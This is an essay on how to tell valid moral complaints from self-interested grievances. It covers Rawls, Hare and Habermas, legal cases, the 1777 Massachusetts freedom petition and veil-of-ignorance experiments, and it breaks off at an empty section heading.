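# Separating Valid Moral Complaints from Self-Interested Grievance

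## What a moral complaint claims

A tenant may object to an eviction, a shopkeeper to a parking scheme, or a religious minority to a law on dress. Some people who object to a rule or practice have been wronged. Others have lost something they had no right to keep, or hope to gain something by protesting, and they often describe their situation in much the same words. Moral philosophers, sociologists of law and judges have all worked on how to tell the two groups apart.

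A moral complaint is a claim that an act, rule or practice wrongs someone, or would wrong someone. A grievance is a feeling of being treated badly, which a person can have whether or not anyone did wrong. A person can have a grievance without voicing it, or make a moral complaint on a stranger's behalf without feeling badly treated themselves. A complaint is valid if its factual claims are true and its underlying principle is sound, whatever the complainant's motive.

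*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) traces how a bad experience turns into an open conflict. One of its examples is asbestosis among shipyard workers, who for a long time took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. They then came to see their breathing as an injury, a step the article calls naming. A worker who holds his employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible has taken a further step, blaming, and now has a grievance. If he tells the employer and asks for a remedy, he makes a claim, and if the employer refuses, the claim becomes a dispute. To have a grievance by the article's definition, the worker must feel wronged and believe that something could be done about it, but the employer need not actually be at fault.

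Much everyday complaining accuses nobody. In *Can't Complain*, Norlock (2017) defends ordinary grumbling about traffic or a dull film because it eases loneliness and lets people share their troubles. She defends it against Kant, who thought people should shrug off losses due to circumstances but feel the utmost displeasure when someone else causes the hurt. Even if Norlock is right about grumbling, we may still need Kant's distinction between misfortune and wrong. A moral complaint alleges a wrong, because it holds some person or institution to account.

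### Four questions about a complaint

Four questions come up whenever people argue about a protest, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **Merit:** is the complaint right?
- **Motive:** why does the complainant make it?
- **Sincerity:** does the complainant believe it?
- **Standing:** does this particular person have the right to press it?

An invented example shows how the merit of a complaint is separate from the motive for making it. A hospital ward shares out night shifts by rota, and all the nurses who work nights have the same contract. Ana works twice as many nights as the others. Ben works half as many because the manager likes him. A new manager then evens out the rota. Chloe and Dev work only days, so they have nothing to gain either way.

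| | Valid complaint | Invalid complaint |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested** | Ana complains, under the old rota, that she works double the nights of colleagues on the same contract. | Ben complains that the new rota is unfair to him because he now works more nights than before. |
| **Disinterested** | Chloe complains on Ana's behalf about the old rota. | Dev misreads the new rota, thinks that Ben has double nights, and complains on Ben's behalf. |

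Ana is right, even though she would benefit from a change. Most people wronged by a rule would benefit from changing it, so discounting every self-interested complaint would mean discounting most victims' complaints. Dev has no stake, but that does not correct his misreading.

A complainant's motive has some use as evidence. If a complaint rests on facts that only the complainant knows, their interest in the outcome is a reason to look for confirmation. Inquirers do not need to ask about motive when they can check the facts independently, for example by counting the shifts on a posted rota.

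Whether a complaint is sincere is a separate question from whether it is valid. Norlock cites the psychologist Robin Kowalski, who defines complaining as "an expression of dissatisfaction whether subjectively experienced or not". This definition covers a customer who fakes annoyance to get a refund, which the shop may still owe. Ben, by contrast, may be sincere, because he has had light rotas for so long that an ordinary one feels like a punishment.

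Questions of standing arise when someone answers a criticism by challenging the critic. *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* (2025) includes the retort "Who are you to blame me?" among its everyday examples. Todd (2024), in *Let's See You Do Better*, argues that people should criticise something by a given standard only if they do better by that standard themselves, and that this norm covers all criticism, including criticism with no moral content. In his opening case, a teenager mocks a classmate's drawing of a dragon, and the classmate invites him to draw a better one. Todd says all sides accept that a critic's own failings have no bearing on whether the criticism is correct.

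The two challenges are easy to confuse. Todd gives the case of a teenager who tells her parents that they too went to parties with alcohol when they were young. She may mean that they are in no position to blame her. She may also mean that the parties did them no harm, so going to one isn't wrong, which is an argument about merit. Some philosophers doubt that standing matters at all. If it does, and Ana once ran a rota and spared her own friends the night shifts, her colleagues might fairly tell her that she is the wrong person to complain. Her count of the shifts would still be accurate, and Chloe could present it in her place.

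### Resentment and envy

The best-known account of what separates a moral complaint from mere unhappiness at another person's good fortune is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Rawls distinguishes moral feelings from others by the explanation a person would give for them. Someone who says they fear punishment has explained anxiety, but not guilt. To explain guilt, they have to refer to a right or a wrong, such as having taken more than a fair share. Rawls imagines a man raised in a strict sect that forbade the theatre, who no longer believes in the prohibition but feels uneasy whenever he sees a play. Rawls denies that this is guilt proper, since the man has no intention of apologising to anyone or of staying away next time.

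Rawls applies the same idea to people who have less than others. He defines envy as a tendency to view the greater good of others with hostility even though their good fortune takes nothing away from us. An envious person will accept a loss to shrink the gap, leaving both people worse off. Envy can be explained without a moral principle, since it is enough that the other person has more and that this hurts. Resentment does need a principle, because people who resent having less must think that the difference comes from unjust institutions or wrongful conduct. Rawls requires them to be ready to show "why certain institutions are unjust or how others have injured them".

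Rawls also describes the reverse of envy, which matters when people who are already better off complain. A better-off person may want those with less to stay where they are and begrudge them any gain that would bring them level. Rawls calls this grudgingness, or jealousy of one's position. He calls it spite when it extends to denying others things the better-off person neither needs nor could use. Like envy, these attitudes don't depend on a claim of injustice.

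An observer can easily mistake resentment for envy. Rawls considers the suggestion that envy is widespread in poor peasant societies, where people believe that the total stock of wealth is more or less fixed. If they are right, one family's gain is another's loss, and justice would call for equal shares. A villager who objects to a neighbour's new wealth would then be expressing resentment, "which might or might not prove to be justified". Whether it is justified depends partly on the economic question of whether wealth in the village really is fixed.

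Rawls thinks envy is sometimes morally relevant. Some disparities are so large that they wound the self-respect of those at the bottom, and nobody could reasonably ask them to feel otherwise. He calls their envy excusable and says that people can resent a society for making them envious. That resentment is a moral complaint against the arrangement that permits the disparity.

Envy and resentment are harder to separate than this summary may suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* entry reports that much of the psychological literature treats envy as a response to perceived injustice, while most philosophers distinguish it from resentment. The claim that envy is not a moral feeling has a strong form (envy never involves a moral complaint) and a weak one (envy need not involve one). The entry also describes a reading on which envy involves judging an unequal outcome to be worse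 from an impartial point of view. On that reading, moral considerations bear on whether the envy is apt, which makes it much harder to distinguish from resentment.

The weak form is enough for sorting complaints. It allows for a common case, also mentioned in the encyclopedia entry, in which a person starts from rancour and then finds a moral complaint to justify it. Once the person states the complaint, others can examine it, whatever feeling came before.

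### Why a complaint can be tested

Someone who complains of a wrong makes at least two claims that could be false, while someone who only envies a colleague makes none. Ana says that she works double the nights, and she relies on a principle, roughly that people on the same contract should share the unpleasant shifts equally. A colleague can dispute her count or her principle, perhaps arguing against the principle that nurses with young children should do fewer nights. An inquirer can ask Ana whether she would accept her principle for everyone, even if she were in Ben's place, whether she still applies it when different people win and lose, and whether anyone affected has a stronger objection to it than others have to the alternatives.

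None of this shows that a resentful person is right. Rawls points out that someone who wrongly believes he took more than his share still feels real guilt, because his explanation for the feeling is of the right kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise counts a reaction as resentment if it is a moral evaluation, justified or not. So the depth or sincerity of a feeling cannot settle whether the complaint that goes with it has merit.

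Rawls applies this point to both sides of arguments about equality. Conservative writers have often attributed egalitarian movements to envy. Rawls replies that they must first argue that the equality in question is unjust and would eventually leave everyone worse off, including the disadvantaged. He says that egalitarians who call their opponents grudging also need to argue carefully for the charge. In both cases the accuser has to examine what the other side believes about justice and the facts, and so has to address the complaint itself.

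Rawls imagines two egoists, people who act justly only when it pays, one of whom deceives the other. He argues that neither has a ground for complaint, because neither accepts the principles of justice that a complaint would have to cite. On his view, they can be angry but cannot feel resentment. This seems right about what an egoist can sincerely say, and perhaps about the egoist's standing to say it, but it does not follow that the deception was innocent. A bystander who accepts a principle against deceiving people could still condemn it, citing the same facts and the same principle as if the victim had been honest.

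Kitcher (2022), in *Naturalising Kant*, proposes a procedure for testing complaints. It begins with listening to the complaints of actual people. Since no society could examine every complaint, the inquirers rank them by urgency and take up those whose remedy would bring the most relief if the complaint is justified. They then ask whether the complainants have good grounds, and look for a remedy only if they do. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, a review of Kitcher's book on the subject, lists the principles behind this procedure. Under these principles, resentment makes a situation only *prima facie* problematic (problematic at first sight), and a proper inquiry has to decide whether it really is.

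### Three kinds of invalid complaint

Complaints can fail in many ways, including simple mistakes like Dev's. Three kinds of failed complaint are especially troublesome because the people who make them have a reason to keep making them.

Economists use "rent-seeking" to mean trying to win or keep a gain through rules instead of by producing something of value. For example, nurses with a certain certificate might ask their hospital to bar everyone else from well-paid overtime, citing patient safety, even though the certificate has nothing to do with the work. They are right that patients should be safe, but the rule would not make patients safer.

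Entitled backlash is organised resistance to a change by people who stand to lose an advantage they had no right to. Ben's complaint becomes backlash once he gathers other favoured nurses to fight the new rota. These people typically do lose something, and they may well be sincere. Their mistake is in the baseline, the situation they measure the loss against. Ben compares the new rota with his old one, but a fair baseline would be an equal share of nights.

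A strategic complaint is one that the complainant does not believe but makes for its effect on others. A nurse who wants the manager's job might denounce a rota she thinks is fair to make the manager look bad. Such a complaint could be about almost anything.

The three can overlap. The nurses with the certificate may have persuaded themselves that patient safety is at stake, or they may know that it is a pretext and be rent-seeking through a strategic complaint. The labels also prove less than their users tend to think. Someone can say something true without believing it, and people who organise to keep an advantage sometimes do have a claim to it. A complaint is invalid only if its facts are wrong or its principle does not hold.

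American courts have had to decide whether to examine a complaint's merit or its motive first. American law generally shields people from antitrust liability (liability for suppressing competition) when they petition the government for redress, including by suing. According to the US Supreme Court syllabus in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), they lose that shield when a petition is "a mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor. Columbia had sued Professional Real Estate Investors for infringement, and Professional Real Estate Investors called the suit a sham solely on the ground that Columbia did not honestly believe in its own claim. The Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, so a judge considers the plaintiff's state of mind only if the suit fails that test of merit. The bar for plaintiffs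 is low, since a suit can lose and still have had a reasonable basis.

These distinctions are harder to apply to three historical cases than to a ward rota. Enslaved people petitioned legislatures for their freedom, and their complaint was valid and as self-interested as a complaint can be. When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, planters demanded compensation for the loss of people whom the law had let them own. Taxi-licence owners protested when ride-hailing companies such as Uber began to carry passengers without the licences the owners had paid for. Their case is the most mixed of the three, because the licences kept competitors out, but the owners had bought them under rules set by public authorities.

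### Two ways of getting it wrong

Dismissing a valid complaint harms somebody, and so does accepting an invalid one. If the hospital dismisses Ana's complaint, she goes on working double nights. If it accepts Ben's, it has to find someone to cover the shifts he drops, and that may well be Ana.

Kellogg's review gives an example of a dismissed complaint. In 1872 Virginia Louise Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis and was refused. She took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine male justices declined to read the Fourteenth Amendment's phrase "all persons" as giving her the vote. Women did not gain a constitutional right to vote until the Nineteenth Amendment took effect in 1920.

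People disagree about which error is more common. Some legal commentators held that "frivolous" suits were clogging the courts, but Felstiner and colleagues, writing at the time, suspected that the larger problem might be that too few wrongs were perceived, pursued and remedied. They noted that only a small fraction of injurious experiences ever become disputes, and that most of the rest drop out early, before any official hears of them. An office that examines only the complaints it receives will miss these cases, however good its tests are.

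A test that accepts fewer invalid complaints usually dismisses more valid ones. The Supreme Court's rule favours accepting complaints. It protects some lawsuits brought in bad faith so that people with reasonable claims need not fear an inquiry into their motives. How far a test should favour acceptance depends partly on the proportion of complaints that are valid. Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints, half of them valid, and its test accepts 90 per cent of the valid ones and 20 per cent of the invalid ones. It accepts 450 valid complaints and 100 invalid ones, and wrongly dismisses 50 valid ones. If a campaign then sends in 4,000 more complaints, all invalid, the same test accepts 900 invalid complaints and 450 valid ones, so two in three of the complaints it accepts are invalid. The office might switch to a stricter test that accepts only 5 per cent of invalid complaints but also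 only 60 per cent of valid ones. It would then accept 225 invalid complaints and 300 valid ones, and would wrongly dismiss 200 valid complaints instead of 50.

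## Can the complaint be stated as a general rule?

A complaint passes the generalizability test if the complainant would accept the rule behind it for everyone, including when they are in the other party's place. Ana's complaint passes because she could still ask for equal nights if she had the light rota. Ben's complaint is less likely to pass. He objects that he now works more nights than before, so his rule must be something like "nobody's nights should go up". But that rule would have stopped his old manager from giving him a light rota, because someone else had to take the nights he dropped.

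### Rawls's complaint procedure

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, turns this idea into a procedure that a whole society could follow. He imagines people with established practices, meaning activities defined by a system of rules, such as markets, trials or games. These people look after their own interests, or their family's. They can foresee roughly what a practice will do to them, and they can stick to their decisions. They don't much mind others being better off, unless they suspect injustice. They also need one another's cooperation, and they are equal enough in power that nobody can normally dominate the rest.

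From time to time these people discuss whether anyone has a legitimate complaint about their institutions. They go about it in a fixed order:

1. They hear no complaints at first, and try to agree on the principles for judging them.
2. Each person proposes the principles on which they want their own complaints tried.
3. Each understands that, if the others accept these principles, the same principles will decide the others' complaints.
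4. Hearings begin only when everyone is roughly of one mind about the principles.
5. The principles then bind everyone on future occasions, whose details nobody can know.

The people in this story know their present circumstances, so each of them could think of a principle that would win the current dispute. Rawls expects them to hold back because the same principle might count against them later. He wants nobody to be able "to tailor the canons of a legitimate complaint" to their own situation and then drop them when they stop being useful. He says the restrictions they would accept are like those people would keep in mind when designing a practice in which an enemy would assign them their place.

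Suppose ten nurses share 57 night shifts a month (ignoring Ana's double share). Under the principle that suits Ben, the manager's favourite works 3 nights and the other nine work 6 each. Under equal sharing, everyone works 5.7. Ben is the favourite now, but managers leave. If *p* is the chance that he will be the next manager's favourite, he can expect to work 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 3*p*, nights a month. That is fewer than 5.7 only if *p* is above one in ten, which is exactly his chance if the next manager is equally likely to favour any of the ten nurses. So if Ben knows nothing about future managers, his principle gains him nothing on average, and if he is cautious and plans for the worst, he will prefer equal shares. But if he is sure he can charm every manager, he will still propose favouritism, so the procedure works only on people who are unsure of their future position.

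Rawls thinks people in this situation could settle on two principles, though he offers this as a plausible story, not a proof. The first gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for all. The second allows an inequality only if everyone can expect to benefit from it and the positions that carry the extra benefits are open to all. A large gain to one person therefore does not justify a loss to another.

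Rawls says that under these principles critics must speak from a position within the practice, such as tenant or night nurse, and not for a named person whose share has gone up or down. Ana can complain as a nurse who works nights. Ben can complain only as the manager's favourite who has lost a favour, and being the favourite is not a position within the practice.

Rawls also thinks it matters when people object. People who have knowingly accepted the benefits of a fair practice generally can't escape their duties under it by calling it unjust only when their turn comes to obey. If they reject the practice, they should say so in advance, as far as they can, and not accept its benefits. Ben's colleagues can hold this against him, since he never objected to the rota while it suited him. The argument doesn't count against people who got no benefits and had no way out.

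### Hare and Habermas

The people in Rawls's account avoid bad principles because they worry about the future. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the English moral philosopher R. M. Hare argues that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges that a person ought to do something in one situation must judge the same of anyone in a situation with the same general features. In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. B would like to say that he ought to have A locked up, but then he has to agree that C ought to have him locked up, and he probably won't. The argument still works if B has no debts, because he can imagine being in A's position, with A's wishes.

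One honest person with some imagination can apply Hare's test, with no need for a meeting or for uncertainty. The test can also cover the complainant's conduct. Rawls credits Hare with stressing that people who accept a moral principle generally act on it, unless they can give a special explanation. Rawls adds that a man whose moral judgments always matched his interests could be suspected of having no morality at all.

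The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) objected to leaving the test to one person. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) traces the mistake to Kant, who assumed that each of us can imagine being in everyone else's situation. That assumption might hold among people with similar lives. In a society with many traditions, Habermas thinks, the people concerned have to debate the proposed rule together, each testing it from their own understanding of themselves and the world.

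Habermas states the test as a principle of universalization (U). A norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, how everyone's following it would foreseeably affect each person's interests and value-orientations. He also requires that the argument be open to anyone who could make a relevant contribution, that all participants be sincere and have an equal chance to speak, and that only the better reasons lead anyone to accept or reject a claim.

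Habermas separates an agreement in this sense from a contract, which each party may sign for selfish reasons. An agreement rests on reasons that convince everyone involved, so it depends largely on whether they share an interest. All the nurses on a ward have an interest in safe staffing at night and in seeing the rota early, so they could agree on rules about both. But nurses with school-age children want a rule on August leave that favours them, and nurses with long service want a different one. There may be no rule that is equally good for all, in which case they can only bargain.

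Most everyday disputes involve some competing interests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* entry, Habermas expects few moral norms to seem justified even within a single society, because the standard is demanding, and he gives bargaining under agreed procedures a place in politics alongside moral argument. A shopkeeper who objects to a parking scheme may be right that it hurts his trade but have no moral complaint if the scheme is a fair compromise between drivers, residents and shops.

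People can still have a moral complaint about how a bargain came about. Rawls discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians within earshot of each other. Matthew plays the trumpet and would rather both of them played at once than neither. Luke plays the piano and prefers silence to the din. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's calculation gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls adds that if Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would let him play whenever he liked. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls writes. Luke could complain that nobody's share should depend on how well they put up with noise, and he could accept that rule even if he were the drummer.

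### The Massachusetts petition of 1777

In January 1777, six months after the Declaration of Independence, a group of Black petitioners made the case for freedom to the Massachusetts legislature. In the text published by Colonial Williamsburg, they claimed "in common with all other Men, a natural and unalienable right to that freedom" which they believed God had given equally to all mankind. They added that they had "never forfeited" that freedom "by any compact".

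The complaint can easily be stated as a general rule that covers everyone and names no group. If the petitioners had come to power over their former owners, their own rule would have forbidden them to enslave anyone. By mentioning a compact, the petitioners address the likely objection that people can lose their freedom by their own agreement. They allow for that exception and point out that it does not apply to them.

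Defenders of slavery would have had trouble stating their position as a general rule. A slaveholder needed a rule that let him own other people without letting other people own him. He could say that the strong may enslave the weak, but then he would have to accept slavery himself if someone stronger captured him. Or he could limit the rule to people of African descent, but then he would have to explain why descent should matter.

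The legislators were also fighting a war in the name of the petitioners' principle. Library of America (2020) notes that the petition's opening and closing passages repeat, almost word for word, a petition of May 1774. The new middle part argues from natural law and says the petitioners are following America's example in its quarrel with Britain. A legislator who rejected the petition in 1777 had to explain why an argument that was valid against the king did not also apply to legislators like himself.

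Some of the petition's signers were already free, so they were not asking for their own freedom. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Petition for freedom* page attributes it to Prince Hall, who was free, as were three of the other seven signers. The status of the remaining four is uncertain. Free and enslaved people could endorse the same rule, and the argument for it was equally good from either.

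Passing the test did not win the petitioners their freedom. An editorial note to Hall's *Petition for Freedom to the Massachusetts Council and the House of Representatives* dates the end of slavery in the state to 1783, when its highest court interpreted the 1780 constitution as guaranteeing liberty to all men. In New Hampshire, Prince Whipple and 18 others asserted the same right in 1779, and the legislature dismissed their petition as ill-timed during a war. According to the National Park Service, five of them later gained their freedom and the other 14 died enslaved. The state senate voted to free those 14 in 2013.

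### Rules that fit only one group

A rule can name no one and still serve the interests of the people proposing it. An enslaver can state a rule that permits slavery without naming anyone. Nurses who want to keep well-paid overtime for holders of their certificate can propose that "only certified nurses may work overtime," which mentions no names and applies to everybody. With enough detail, a general description can pick out a single person.

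Rawls's procedure is supposed to discourage this, since the rule might later count against the people who proposed it. But a nurse who has passed the exam knows that she will always have passed it, and a white slaveholder knew that he would never be of African descent. When a rule depends on a permanent trait, uncertainty about the future does little to restrain people who have it. Rawls's assumption of roughly equal power also fails here, because enslavers had no need to agree on principles with the people they enslaved. He answers that even in a case like slavery, people can ask what principles they would propose to one another "supposing each to be similarly circumstanced". In *A Theory of Justice* he went further and imagined a choice of principles behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from people who they are, including their wealth, talents and social position, so that they can't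 draft a rule to favour their own race.

An inquirer can also ask what purpose a rule's specific wording serves. If the certified nurses' rule is meant to protect patients, as they say, they should be just as happy with "only nurses who can do the work safely may work overtime". But the certificate has nothing to do with the work, so that rule would let in their uncertified colleagues, and the certified nurses would probably object. Rawls's second principle similarly requires that positions with special benefits be open to all in a fair competition on merit. He says that those shut out would normally be justified in feeling unjustly treated, even if they gained from the arrangement.

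### The fanatic

Some people accept a terrible rule even when it counts against them. Hare's example is a Nazi who believes that Jews should be exterminated and would agree that he should die too if he discovered he was of Jewish descent. Hare calls such a person a fanatic. A fanatic passes Hare's test, though Hare expected true fanatics to be rare because most people who hold such views have never seriously imagined being the victim.

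Milder fanatics exist in ordinary workplaces. Suppose a nurse complains about colleagues who stay home with flu. He has always worked through flu himself and would not ask to stay home in their place. He is not self-interested, and he follows the rule he applies to everyone else, but the rule makes patients ill. His complaint still passes the test because the test measures what he is willing to put up with, and he is willing to put up with too much.

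Under (U), the nurse's willingness to live by his own rule isn't enough, because the patients and the sick colleagues must also be able to accept it. Habermas's principle depends on what people *could* accept when only good reasons move them, so the nurse can't block a sensible sick-leave policy by stubbornly refusing to agree. But someone still has to judge whether he has a good reason to refuse, and his willingness to live by his own rule doesn't answer that.

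### Complaints that only some people can make

A wheelchair user who complains about a library with steps at the door seems to be in the opposite position from the fanatic, because her complaint is strong but most people could never make it for themselves. Her complaint can still be stated as a general rule, "everyone entitled to use the library should be able to get in", which all the library's users already rely on. Stating it as "wheelchair users should have a ramp" makes it sound like a request for something extra, even though the steps are themselves a provision for people who can walk.

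A complaint can also be stated too generally. "Everyone should have the same entrance" is a general rule, but a flight of steps satisfies it. Habermas says that equal treatment means "equal treatment of unequals", and Rawls's 1958 paper helps to explain which equality matters. Rawls says that people who protest about inequality usually object to how a practice distributes the things people want or want to avoid, not to others having different roles. Nobody minds that a baseball team has both a pitcher and a catcher. The library distributes access to books, and the steps keep that from her.

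Whether a complaint sounds like a general rule can depend on how it is described, as American law on pregnancy shows. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian insurance scheme that paid workers who were temporarily unable to work but excluded normal pregnancy. The majority reasoned that the scheme separated pregnant women from non-pregnant persons, a group that included both women and men. Described that way, the complaint comes from a group with an unusual condition. Congress used a different description in the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which requires employers to treat pregnant workers like others who are similar "in their ability or inability to work". The complaint then rests on the rule that people who temporarily can't work should get the same support, which a worker with a broken leg would also accept.

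Rent-seekers can also state their demands as general rules, as the certified nurses did when they appealed to patient safety. The remedy is to check whether the specific demand follows from the rule. If everyone entitled to use the library should be able to get in, and one of them uses a wheelchair, the library needs a ramp or something equivalent. But nothing about the certificate follows from the rule that patients should be safe.

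### Arguing on unequal terms

Finding the right description takes skill, and it helps to have the education and standing that make officials listen. Jaggar and Tobin (2013) argue in *Situating Moral Justification* that Habermas's method goes wrong when the people involved differ in power and culture. They set four conditions for any method of justifying moral claims. The disputants must find it plausible that the method gives its results authority, and they must be able to take part in it. Nobody may abuse power or exploit another's vulnerability while using it. The actions it recommends must be realistic options for everyone involved.

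Jaggar and Tobin's main example is poverty. Westerners usually define it by money and what money buys, whereas some indigenous Australians regard themselves as poor if they lack kin relationships. The monetary definition is so widespread that it looks universal, while the other looks like a local preference. A method that admits only universal considerations will then favour the monetary definition. Jaggar and Tobin connect this with the decades after the Second World War, when low national income served as a reason for development projects that destroyed environments and sustainable ways of life. They do not blame Habermas for those projects, but they think his kind of reasoning makes them easy to rationalise.

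Jaggar and Tobin make similar points about the discussion itself. People whose reasons are religious must translate them into general terms or lose their place as full participants. Formal equality rules out communities that defer to the wisdom of elders. The powerful have more say over what is discussed, what counts as evidence and when the discussion should end, and some people lack the words for what has happened to them. Jaggar and Tobin also doubt that people can take up one another's point of view. They quote the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who thinks it would be "moral hubris of the worst sort" to suppose that one could grasp a Holocaust survivor's experience through imagination. This objection is more serious for Hare, who relies on imagination, than for Habermas, who wants survivors to speak for themselves.

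Habermas has a good reply to some of this. Jaggar and Tobin quote (U)'s background from a 1990 book, and early versions of the principle mentioned only interests. The 1998 version adds value-orientations, which Habermas says is meant to prevent particular groups and their worldviews from being marginalised. He also expects participants to be willing to revise the language in which they describe themselves and others. A meeting that takes the donors' definition of poverty for granted breaks those rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding that an argument violated Habermas's conditions casts doubt on its result.

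Jaggar and Tobin's argument also relies on a general rule, which they regard as uncontroversial: no method of reasoning has moral authority if it is biased from the start against any of those involved. They keep the ideal of discussion without domination and reject only the idea that a single model could achieve it everywhere. The Australian objection can be stated as a general rule as well. The rule could be that nobody should measure a people's poverty by a standard that leaves out what those people most need, and a Western economist could accept that for his own country.

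Jaggar and Tobin anticipate this kind of answer. They reply that inequality is the normal human condition, so a theory should deal with it from the start rather than leave it to practice. They seem to be right about actual hearings. The official running a hearing often can't tell whether silence means consent, and he may not notice that the terms of the discussion are his own. He can use (U) to reopen a decision that left people out, but he should not use it to dismiss a complaint because the complainant speaks of ancestors or God, at least until someone has tried to restate it.

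However, restating a complaint as a general rule can leave out what matters most to the person making it. A woman who objects to a ban on religious dress may mean that God requires her to cover her hair. Non-believers can accept the general rule that people should be free to dress as their religion requires, but that rule omits her claim about what God requires.

### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

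Psychologists have tried to get people to judge impartially by asking them to choose as if they did not know who they would be. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. One group first said what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of living, and not pushing would give them one in six. Everyone then judged the ordinary version of the case, and those who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of pushing.

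The effect also appeared with real money. In Marketplace's *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020), a radio interview, Huang describes a choice about where to send a $200 donation. In the exercise, participants had a one-in-three chance of being the American who would benefit and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians. Afterwards, they were more likely to give the money to the Indian charity than people who had not done the exercise.

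Huang and her colleagues tested whether the exercise just gets people to think about numbers. They gave 735 participants a dilemma about a self-driving car that could hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. One group imagined having a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian. The comparison group did similar arithmetic with the odds reversed, so they imagined that they were probably the passenger. The first group was more likely to say afterwards that the car should save the nine. Only that group had imagined an equal chance of being each person, so the difference probably comes from impartiality.

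None of this shows directly that the exercise removes self-interest, since the participants had no personal stake in the footbridge case. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) came closer with *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, which asked Americans during the pandemic who should get a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old had arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and either would live to 80 if saved. Without the exercise, older participants tended to oppose giving the ventilator to the younger patient, but those who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient tended to favour it. The result held in a first study of 414 people and in a repeat with 1,276.

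The researchers think the older participants changed their minds because the exercise removed a self-serving bias, which fits other evidence that people's views of fairness tend to follow their interests. But "first come, first served" is also a principle that older people could hold sincerely. The exercise described the options in years of life, 15 against 55, which may have led people towards the principle that counts years. The study had no comparison group with a similar exercise, because the researchers wanted to know what the whole procedure would do in practice.

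Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed data from 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees for a cash bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense, with a computer assistant to help. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible. The second option favoured players with good fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs and some afterwards.

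In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were about nine times as high behind the veil, though with only 209 people in the analysis, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38. The ratio was 2.6 and 2.2 in the next two studies, which were much larger. The effect still appeared in a fourth study, in which the researchers told participants that the other players were computer programs. In the fifth, participants saw charts of the outcomes but the rules were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer detectable. The researchers suggest that people need a principle in words before they reason about it morally, which would support asking a complainant to put the rule into a sentence.

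The two sets of experiments seem to favour different principles. Huang and her colleagues' participants moved towards the greatest total benefit, while Weidinger and colleagues' participants moved towards helping those with least. Long before these experiments, Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, and the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total. The choices on offer may explain part of the difference between the experiments. In the trolley case the largest group was also the group with most to lose, but in the harvesting game it was not. Either way, two people can reason impartially and reach different rules, so two complaints that pass the generalizability test may conflict.

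Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people kept to their choice once they knew their position, which is close to what Rawls's fifth step requires. After the game, they gave participants new fields at random and asked which rule they would want for another round. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a field that made that rule a bad deal for them. Of these, 66 per cent kept to the rule if they had first chosen it behind the veil, against 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it, about three in ten kept to their rule in both groups. The second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to a principle.

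## Does the complainant judge like cases alike?

People can agree to a rule and then drop it when it works against them. The consistency test therefore compares a complainant's verdicts on cases that share the features the complaint relies on but have different winners and losers. Complainants pass if they give the same verdict each time or can name a relevant difference between the cases.

### Swapping the case

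An inquirer can run the test in five steps:

1. Write down the principle behind the complaint and the features of the case that it relies on.
2. Find a case with the same features in which the complainant, or someone on their side, comes out ahead. If there isn't one, invent one.
3. Get the complainant's verdict on that case, from their past record if possible.
4. If the two verdicts differ, ask which feature explains the difference.
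5. Try that feature in another case, where it counts against the complainant.

Ana's principle is that people on the same contract should share the unpleasant shifts equally. Suppose the ward never asks parents to work on Christmas Day. Ana has a ten-year-old son, so she always has the day off while her childless colleagues take turns working it. They are all on the same contract, and nobody wants the shift. If Ana thinks the Christmas rota is fair, she has judged two similar cases differently, both times in her own favour.

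Ana may reply that children need their parents at home on Christmas Day, which is a sensible reason. The inquirer can then move to step 5 and consider Elif, another nurse, who has a baby and asks to work fewer nights. If having children excuses people from working on Christmas Day, it presumably counts for something with night shifts too, so Ana should support Elif. If she does, her principle has become "equal shares, with allowances for young children". Ben has no children, so his light rota is still unfair under this principle, and Ana's complaint stands on a better principle than before.

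If Ana opposes Elif's request, it looks as though she treats having children as relevant only when it helps her. She could restore consistency by dropping her complaint about the nights, or by admitting that the Christmas rota is unfair too and taking her turn. The test shows that she can't keep both verdicts and her stated principle, but it doesn't show which of them to give up.

A complainant's record is better evidence than an interview, because people who expect the comparison can adjust their answers. The Massachusetts petitioners of 1777 could draw on such a record, their legislators' own case against Britain.

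### Arguing over which features count

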